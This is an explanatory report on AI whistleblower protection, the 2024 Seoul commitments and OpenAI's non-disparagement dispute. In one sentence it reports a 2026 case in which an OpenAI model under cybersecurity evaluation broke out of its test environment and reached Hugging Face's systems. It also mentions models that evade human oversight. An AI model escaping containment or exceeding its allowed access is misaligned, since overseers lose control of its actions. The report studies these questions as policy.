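# Whistleblower protection and internal reporting channels: what the 2024 Seoul AI commitments left out

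## How do employees report danger at work, and what happens to them?

Whistleblowing is when a current or former worker reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Nurses, accountants, nuclear engineers and intelligence officers have all done it, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have laws that protect whistleblowers in some circumstances. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, a group of AI companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The companies promised internal accountability but made no promise about how employees could report danger or how those who did would be treated. Two weeks later, 13 current and former AI lab employees asked for such promises in an open letter. Most of what researchers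 know about whistleblowing comes from other industries, which have dealt with it for much longer.

### The terms

Researchers mostly use Near and Miceli's 1985 definition of whistleblowing, which *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) describes as standard. Under this definition, current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. This is broader than everyday usage because the practice need not be illegal and the disclosure need not go to the press. It includes someone who raises a concern with her own boss.

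Suppose a technician at a firm that makes lifts notices colleagues signing off brakes that nobody has tested. When she tells her supervisor, she becomes a whistleblower. An *internal reporting channel* is a set route inside the company for raising a concern, such as a hotline or a named officer; she uses one when she rings the compliance number on the canteen wall. *External reporting* takes the concern outside, to a regulator, an independent body or the public, as when she writes to the safety inspectorate or to a journalist. (The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU's general law on whistleblowers, has a narrower usage, in which "external" means the authorities and going to the press is "public disclosure".)

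*Anonymity* means that the recipient does not know who is reporting, as when the technician posts an unsigned note. *Confidentiality* is weaker, because the recipient knows her name but promises not to reveal it. *Retaliation* is harm the employer does to her for reporting, such as putting her on permanent night shifts or dismissing her. The EU definition also covers omissions, so quietly dropping her promotion could count.

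Contracts can silence her before any of this happens. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids her to share the company's information, so if she sends the inspectorate the brake-test logs, the firm may claim a breach. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids her to criticise the company. If she signed one on leaving, she may not tell a trade magazine that she would never ride in one of its lifts, even though the remark reveals no secret. Both kinds of agreement are a concern in AI. Staff with confidentiality agreements might hold back from outside reviewers for fear of breaching them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, also cites employees' fear of losing equity (their shares in the company) and recommends a legal ban on agreements that prohibit criticism about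 risk.

### From discovery to consequences

Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied notes of workers' calls taken by advisers at Public Concern at Work, a UK charity with a free advice line. They coded 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010, and in 868 of them the caller had already raised the concern with someone.

The wrongdoing that employees report is usually recurring (86% of cases), and the person responsible usually ranks above them (72%). Most employees first tell a manager. In the first report, 52% told their line manager and 22% went to higher management, while 7% confronted the wrongdoer directly. Many do not think of themselves as whistleblowers at this point. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite an earlier American study in which Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers. Many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told a manager, expected the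 manager to fix the problem, and became more determined only when the company tried to discredit or punish them.

The most common response is that nothing happens. Only 16.1% of the British callers believed their first attempt had led to a serious investigation. So people try again, mostly inside the organisation. Of the 868 callers, 484 raised the concern a second time, 142 a third time and 22 a fourth. These are minimum figures, since a caller may have carried on without ringing back. Higher management was the most frequent recipient at the second attempt, with 33%, and about 60% of those who tried a third time were still reporting internally. Some ended up filing a personal grievance, which is a poor fit because a grievance procedure leaves the employee to prove a complaint, whereas a whistleblower is closer to a witness passing on information.

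Workers go to outside bodies late, if at all. Of the 1,516 reports in the sample, 80.7% were internal, 16.6% external and 2.7% to a trade union. Regulators seemed less likely to neglect a concern that the worker had already raised elsewhere, but with other outside recipients, such as the police, members of parliament and charities, the share of callers who saw no action grew with each attempt. Most people who use an internal specialist channel, such as a hotline, have already told a manager, who can guess who made the report. A promise to keep their identity confidential therefore protects them less than it seems to.

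The consequences for the worker vary with rank. Managers and administrative staff were the most likely to lose their jobs after a first attempt, and executives received the most support. Where management did retaliate, formal measures such as demotion, suspension or dismissal were the most common kind at every stage, and they became more common as the process went on. But callers mentioned how management had treated them in only 38.1% of the cases. The researchers infer that the others called mainly because their report had achieved nothing. As they acknowledge, their sample over-represents failed reports, since a worker whose boss fixes the problem promptly has no reason to call an advice line.

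### Channels and protections

The British callers had two complaints, that nobody acted and that the employer punished them. The first calls for a channel, which is a place to take a concern, and the second for a protection, which limits what the employer may do to the worker afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, and it treats the choice of recipient as a separate design question. A company can offer both a channel and protection. Microsoft, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tells employees that they can use its existing channels to raise concerns about its safety framework, "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". These are three separate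 promises, and the company could keep any of them while breaking the others.

People are afraid to use a reporting channel that doesn't protect them. According to Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses*, a survey by the accounting firm EY found that the number of global organisations with whistleblowing hotlines had doubled since 2022. Yet 54% of those who had used such channels at large international businesses and public bodies said they had faced pressure not to use them.

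The loss of the *Titan* submersible shows the opposite failure, in which an employee had a legal right to complain and an agency to complain to, but his warning was not acted on. David Lochridge, director of marine operations at OceanGate, the company that built the vessel, raised safety concerns about its first hull. After losing his job, he complained in February 2018 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, alleging that the company had dismissed him for speaking up. OceanGate responded by suing him over a confidentiality agreement, CBS News reported. A federal law, the Seaman's Protection Act, was meant for such cases, but investigators later found that OSHA had not properly followed up the complaint. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* reports their view that better follow-up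 between OSHA and the Coast Guard might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its *Titanic* dives. In June 2023 the vessel imploded and killed five people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes, and "an ineffective whistleblower process" among the other factors.

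Even sound legal protection usually takes effect after the worker has been harmed. British law lets workers who have been dismissed or otherwise harmed seek redress at an employment tribunal, and Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* notes that people often misunderstand this or how to qualify. Most whistleblowers who took part in that research felt their employer had victimised them. EU law helps employees somewhat, since an employee need only show that she reported and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove a legitimate reason for its actions.

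Protection also depends on the channel an employee uses. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing laws tend to apply only if the worker reports on a qualifying topic and follows the set procedure. A technician whose report is accurate can therefore lose her protection by telling the wrong person.

### Thirty cases

There is little public information about who blows the whistle and why, partly because some people report in secret and agencies keep their names confidential. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) try to fill some of this gap for governments that might want a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and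 three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases, which include Lochridge's, run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

Of these thirty people, 57–67% suffered retaliation. The lower figure assumes there was no retaliation where information is missing, and the higher figure assumes there was. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. The episode damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it.

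Half of the employees' first reports (15 of 30) went straight to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of their last reports.

That first number seems to conflict with the British data, in which three-quarters of callers began with a manager. The two samples are biased in opposite directions. Beri and Baker took theirs from lists of famous cases, in all of which the report had some effect, and a concern that a supervisor settles quietly does not become famous. Most callers to the advice line were making no progress with their concerns. Both sets of data show people turning to more independent recipients after each disappointment, and that is the more reliable finding.

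Fame probably skews the other figures too. Beri and Baker think their 13% for anonymity is too low for whistleblowers in general, because a named person makes a better news story. They also suspect distress plays a part, since people under severe stress may not plan their own protection well. The 57–67% for retaliation could be too high, because retaliation also makes news. Still, in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *GBES 2023*, a global survey of employees, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. That figure covers perceived retaliation for reporting any kind of misconduct, and it is lower than Beri and Baker's but of similar size. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's (2025) update for the United States found employees less likely than in 2020 to perceive retaliation, and also less likely to report the misconduct they saw.

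The sample has only 30 cases, 73% of them American and none from an AI company. It also leaves out people who saw something and kept quiet, so it cannot establish what separates them from those who spoke, though Beri and Baker recorded what they could about silent colleagues. The whistleblowers had to overcome fear of retaliation in at least 43% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, and fear of the social consequences of reporting in at least 47%. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and money played a role in 27% of cases.

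The two researchers derive ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office from this. Several follow closely from the cases: a ban on retaliation, ideally one that officials enforce without waiting for a complaint; witness protection where there are threats of violence; anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, with enough security to keep names secret; and a body that advises people who are unsure whether what they have seen is a violation. Others concern the office itself, which should have enough money and staff, publicise itself through press releases and mandatory training, and win trust through endorsements from officials and industry leaders. The whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, is a warning about understaffing. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and, by one account, has only 30 to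 50 people to sort them.

Beri and Baker also recommend fines large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking a rule, with a share of each fine going to the person who reported it. The SEC pays 10–30%. They would pay a higher share in AI if the fines are not large enough, because employees may be giving up lucrative careers in a small and close-knit industry. The share must be less than the whole fine, or an employer and employee could collude to break the law and share the gain. Only four people in the sample used a procedure that could have paid them anything, so the argument for rewards rests mostly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether payment crowds out moral motives. The scheme is also difficult to apply to AI because a fine requires a broken rule, and an employee may be worried about a danger that no rule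 yet covers.

### Why AI labs depend on insiders

Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what anyone learns about a frontier AI developer's practices is what the developer deliberately discloses, voluntarily or because it is required to. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness, in which the average score for information about how companies reduce risks was 31%. Trade secrecy hides much of the rest, which is the main reason *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for paying more attention to whistleblowing in AI. If a company skips a safety test, or releases a model against its own written policy, its employees are the people who know. Such a release may break no law, so many existing whistleblower statutes would not protect employees who report it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns that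 employees may also keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, and proposes an audit team inside the company that is independent of management and that employees trust enough to approach.

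## What did the Seoul commitments promise, and what did they leave out about employees?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in a public database of AI policy documents, lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The news service MLex (2025) reported four additions on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

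### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes", and most of it specifies how the company should manage those risks.

Paragraphs I to V concern risk management. For example, a company that worries its next model could help someone make a biological weapon promises to assess that risk before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, with input from trusted actors such as its home government, and explains how it chose that threshold. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold and the steps it will take if the model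 reaches the threshold anyway. If no safeguard is good enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. It also promises to keep investing in its ability to do these things.

Paragraph VI, the only one under the second outcome, covers accountability inside the company, and the last two paragraphs cover openness to outsiders. Companies must report publicly on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with trusted actors. They must also explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks, their safety framework and their adherence to it.

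Before their numbered paragraphs, the Seoul commitments list what the signatories call current best practices. These include red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), information sharing, cybersecurity, ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound, and research on societal risks. The last item is a promise to use frontier AI on "the world's greatest challenges".

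### A close reading of paragraph VI

Paragraph VI is the most likely place for a promise about employee reporting. In it, the companies commit to following paragraphs I to V, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for that purpose.

The "frameworks" here are internal arrangements for holding the company to its own risk rules, separate from its published safety framework. Someone must be responsible for this work and have enough staff and money to do it. The signatories did not specify whom that person reports to, or what a colleague should do if she thinks that person is wrong. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a short review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reads the second outcome as a promise to keep policies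 up to date.

The British government, which co-hosted the summit, had used nearly the same phrase seven months earlier. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a long catalogue of safety practices, includes the heading "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms". The examples under it are a board that signs off the company's policy, named individuals who answer for key decisions, and a separation of roles so that people involved in risk management check one another. These are all arrangements among senior people. A hotline for worried engineers would also fit the phrase, but the government did not include one.

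### Insiders and third parties

The Seoul commitments single out companies' own staff only as a security risk, apart from the unnamed people who will fill the roles in paragraph VI. The best practices include investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who might steal or leak the weights. Companies have good reason to guard against this. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of criminals or a hostile state.

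The companies promise to help outsiders report problems, but not employees. They undertake to encourage "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". A third party might be a security researcher who finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards. The term does not cover an employee who finds the same flaw, or one who learns that the company released the chatbot without finishing its tests.

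This omission is strange because the pledge depends largely on employees, who run the internal evaluations, carry out the internal red-teaming and judge how close a model is to a threshold. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, but her manager decides that the test was flawed and leaves the result out of the company's report. No clause gives the evaluator anywhere to take her objection or stops the company from dismissing her if she takes it to the government.

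### Where the wording came from

The phrases about insiders and third parties had appeared almost word for word in voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023, ten months before Seoul. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven also signed the Seoul commitments.

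The earlier version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has more detail on insiders. In it, companies promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, and to have a "robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

The comparison with trade secrets could matter a great deal to a whistleblower. A company that protects trade secrets looks for people taking confidential information out, and a worker who shows a regulator an unpublished test result is doing that. The companies do not promise in either text to treat her differently from a thief. This risk is inferred from the wording, which concerns weights and not test results. The wording does not show that any company has used such a programme against someone who raised a safety concern.

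The UK paper of October 2023 had much more room to cover the subject. The government published it just before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and described it as a menu of options, not policy. Six of its nine processes correspond to promises companies made in July 2023. One of these is a "reporting structure for vulnerabilities", which the government describes as a way for outsiders to tell a company about safety and security problems. It could cover reports of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), privacy leaks, bias, and models acting against their users' wishes. Employees would probably notice many of these problems first.

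The government also proposed legal safe harbour for security researchers, which would protect them from legal action for reporting vulnerabilities. It explained that established reporting schemes often pair a private notice to the company with publication after a delay because the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to fix the flaw. A whistleblower who tells her manager first and a regulator later relies on the same kind of pressure, but the UK paper offers her no safe harbour.

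Reporting by staff comes up in the part on insider risk, where the government recommends screening, security training, "clear reporting procedures and escalation guidelines", and monitoring for personal issues that affect an employee's work. A worker could use these procedures to report a colleague for copying files, but they seem less suited to reporting the chief executive for releasing a model too early. The paper comes closest to recommending a general channel in its cybersecurity recommendations, which include keeping lines of communication about product security open inside and outside the organisation. An engineer might use these to report a security flaw, but the legal protection that goes with them is for researchers.

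The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code of eleven actions, gives slightly more attention to employees than the Seoul commitments do. In the Seoul Declaration, the participating governments support putting the code into practice but only "note" the companies' new commitments.

Organisations that follow the Hiroshima code should have training and procedures so that staff "are familiar with their duties" and with how the organisation manages risk. This would help an employee recognise a breach, but the code does not ask the organisation to listen if she reports one. The code also calls for internal governance structures, with self-assessment, and for an insider threat programme, in nearly the same words as the White House commitments. Its bounties and prizes are for third parties and users who find flaws after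 release.

One sentence in the Hiroshima code could arguably cover employees. It calls for mechanisms for reporting vulnerabilities to be accessible, where appropriate, to "a diverse set of stakeholders", which could include a company's own engineers. But the sentence is part of an action on flaws and misuse after deployment, so it would not cover a concern about a model still in training. It also offers no protection to anyone who reports a concern.

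### The summits after Seoul

Later summits did not fill the gap. The safety frameworks fell due at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where, Wilhelm notes, the rhetoric emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, to the disappointment of some civil society groups. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) came from governments and international bodies, so it put no new obligations on the companies that had signed in Seoul. The priority about work quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* is that AI should have a good effect on jobs and labour markets, which is a separate matter from how an AI company treats an employee who thinks its model is dangerous.

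About 90 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The only security measures it attributes to companies are "industry-led voluntary measures". The full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) discusses workers under the heading of human capital, as people who need new skills, and has no clause on staff who report problems.

Companies also made pledges at the New Delhi summit. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), one commitment is to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, and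 the other is to improve the testing of AI in under-represented languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", but neither concerns severe risks. The five large companies were still bound by the promises they had made in Seoul, but they added nothing about staff in New Delhi.

### Was the silence a defect?

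Critics of the Seoul commitments at the time focused on weaknesses other than staff reporting. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models in extreme cases but said that "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany a voluntary pledge. The magazine also pointed to the exception for sensitive commercial information. A year later, Wilhelm reported continuing worries about the voluntary nature of the pledge but did not mention staff reporting either. Most of the arguments that follow, on both sides, are therefore inferences from the text of the commitments, although some of the facts behind them come from published sources.

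The main reason to call the silence a defect is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping its word. Under paragraph VII the company reports on itself and decides what is too sensitive to publish. Under paragraph VIII a company with no outside assessors can comply by saying that it has none. Readers of a company's public report could not tell if it had left out a worrying test result. Paragraph VII also provides for sharing more with trusted actors, including governments, but the company chooses what to share. An employee who knew about the missing result and had a protected way to reach someone outside management would give governments and the public a second source.

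Companies had also been slow to carry out an earlier voluntary promise. At Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. In late April 2024, less than a month before Seoul, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to provide this access, as Computer Weekly noted. The delay may have had practical causes, and it isn't evidence of how companies treat their staff. But the institute at least knew it was waiting for access, whereas people outside a company can't know that they are missing an internal test result they have never heard of.

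Two weeks after the summit, staff at the companies wrote in the Right to warn letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but their employers. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", as Computer Weekly reported. Those protections may not cover breaches of the Seoul commitments, because a company can break a voluntary pledge without breaking the law.

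Defenders of the commitments would probably answer first that paragraph VI already has room for a reporting channel. Its phrase "internal accountability and governance frameworks" is broad enough to cover a hotline. Such a channel might even have a better scope than many whistleblower laws, because paragraph VI is tied to paragraphs I to V and the channel would cover breaches of the company's own thresholds, whether or not they were illegal. Some signatories described reporting channels in documents they published later.

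This reply shows only that the text permits a reporting channel. A company without one can also satisfy paragraph VI. The omission also weakens paragraph VII. If paragraph VI had named a reporting channel, paragraph VII would have required each signatory to tell the public how it was implementing one, and readers could have compared the companies' answers. Instead, a company can leave the subject out of its report without breaking any promise.

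A more serious reply is that the 16 original signatories have their headquarters in six countries with very different rules on dismissal, confidentiality and disclosure to the state. The same promise of protection might be legally binding in one country but not in another, and a company cannot protect a worker from prosecution under national law.

But employers control much of what a whistleblower has to fear. In any of these countries, a company can decide not to dismiss someone for raising a safety concern, and not to enforce its own non-disparagement agreement. The drafters could also have allowed for national differences in a clause on staff, as they did elsewhere by qualifying several promises with "as appropriate" and leaving a good deal to each company's home government. The UK government suggested safe harbour for security researchers even though the law on breaking into computer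 systems also varies between countries.

Others might reply that the summit had a narrower purpose, to get companies and governments to agree on how much risk is too much, and that staff policy belonged in another document. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight.

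The pledge also covers subjects other than thresholds, including labelling AI-generated audio and addressing the world's greatest challenges. Staff reporting is more closely connected to thresholds than either of these, because employees will usually know before anyone else whether a model has crossed one.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists whistleblower protections alongside incident reporting, model evaluation and risk management among the things that Californian and EU rules now cover. But those rules came after the Seoul commitments, and lawmakers can require companies to accept terms they would never have volunteered.

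The hosts in Seoul had no such power, which may best explain the omission. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson called them "a historic first" and stressed that companies from the US, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China had all joined. If the hosts wanted as many signatures as possible, every additional demand risked losing one, and legal departments resist clauses that limit what a company may do to its own staff. This is conjecture about the negotiations. Whatever the reason for the omission, the commitments do not help an evaluator whose test result never reached the public report.

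## What did AI lab staff ask for in the June 2024 letter, and why?

Four days before OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Several requests in the Right to warn letter closely match the details of that episode.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

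Staff at start-ups often receive most of their pay as equity, which *vests* (becomes theirs to keep) on a schedule set out in the contract. They tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned, but OpenAI attached a condition to keeping it. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, including a separation letter in which OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning their shares.

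The release came with a non-disparagement agreement. Vox's first report, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), described a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, which a person could break just by admitting that the agreement existed. A clause reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post, has the employee promise to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold point out that the ban covered even criticism based on public facts, so a former researcher who had signed could not have told a journalist that a model's published test results looked alarming.

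OpenAI offered employees nothing for signing except the equity they had already earned. Contracts normally require each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce this one. But a former employee could only find out by risking what might be millions of dollars.

Departing employees also had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time. After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI is a private company, so staff can usually sell their shares only when it arranges such a sale. Someone shut out of every sale might never be able to sell their shares, and OpenAI could still truthfully claim that it had never taken back anyone's vested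 equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### From a forum comment to an open letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a detailed chronology of what followed. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and Kokotajlo takes part in one of its campaigns, so its account is sympathetic to him. On 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Private shares have no market price, so outside estimates of the equity's value differ. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* puts it at about $1.7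 million and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) at about $2 million.

Vox published its first report on 17 May. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The same day, Jan Leike, who had just left as joint head of OpenAI's team on long-term risks, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CNBC.

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. The Seoul summit opened three days later, and on 22 May Vox published documents that raised doubts about his apology. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity, which allowed it to cancel vested shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had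 signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Their signatures do not prove that they read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the terms could have got there without Altman's knowledge. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting the same day.

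The company backed down on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. If OpenAI has kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his vested units.

OpenAI's retreat had limits. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing only "a majority" of past employees, because it made an exception where the promise not to disparage was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and counts five who have disclosed their release. Vox noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from share sales, though a spokesperson said that former employees had always been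 eligible to sell and that the company did not expect this to change. The release also did not affect the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers but still had a duty of confidentiality. Bullock and Arnold observe that one company's promise left every other AI developer free to write the same terms into its contracts.

### Who signed the letter, and their argument

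On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The other six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

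Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had approached Kokotajlo after reading about the exit agreements, represented the group for free. Kokotajlo was blunter in the press than in the letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him telling the *New York Times* that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human can.

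The signatories base their argument on circumstances that all frontier developers share, and they accuse no company by name and describe no incident. They write that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures will not change that (OpenAI was then a business controlled by a non-profit board). The companies know much that outsiders do not about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, but they have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but those employees have signed broad confidentiality agreements.

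The body of the letter does not mention the Seoul summit or its commitments, so it would be wrong to call it a reply to them. The dispute over OpenAI's contracts explains its timing better. Still, part of its argument applies to the Seoul text, in which companies promised to report publicly on their own safety work. The signatories did not think all companies could be relied on to share such information voluntarily.

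### Dangers that break no law

The letter's central legal claim is that protections for people who report illegal acts do not help with many of the risks that worry the signatories, because those risks are not yet regulated. A year later, Bullock and Arnold reached the same view about American law. They considered California's general whistleblower statute the most important protection then available to people at frontier AI companies, and it covers only reports of lawbreaking.

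Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an imaginary company. A routine safety evaluation shows that its new model, after a little jailbreaking, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. To keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially tells a government agency, and the company fires her. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse.

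The employee has to decide whether to report before any disaster, and under a statute like California's she would be staking her job on whether the company has broken a law, which no court has settled. It may have, since misleading the public can be an offence, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a determined prosecutor might win a case after a disaster by reading broad criminal statutes creatively. But courts can take years to settle such questions. When the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal. By the time judges had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not resolve their status until 2005.

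In a less extreme example, the *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the tests meant to stop GPT-4o from causing catastrophic harm, so that it could meet its own May launch date. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, summarised the report in a letter to Altman, noting that employees said the company had "squeezed" its safety protocols. Rushing a voluntary test is unlikely to be illegal, so an employee who reported it to a regulator would have had little legal protection in California.

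US law already protects some people who report dangers that break no law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They think the federal gap was still open two years after the letter. In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body would have had legal protection.

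### The four requests

The signatories blamed a gap in the law, but they addressed their requests to companies. A company could meet all four requests without a new law. It could also abandon those commitments later unless it wrote them into its contracts, which the signatories did not ask for.

The signatories first asked companies not to make or enforce non-disparagement agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers more than cancellation, so the wording would also protect an employee who kept her shares but whom OpenAI barred from selling them in tender offers. The request is limited to criticism about risk, so a company could still forbid a former employee from complaining publicly about her bonus.

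The signatories also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace a report to them. Staff could also use this channel to bypass managers, who seldom helped the callers to the British advice line. The letter does not name the independent organisation or explain how the anonymity would work.

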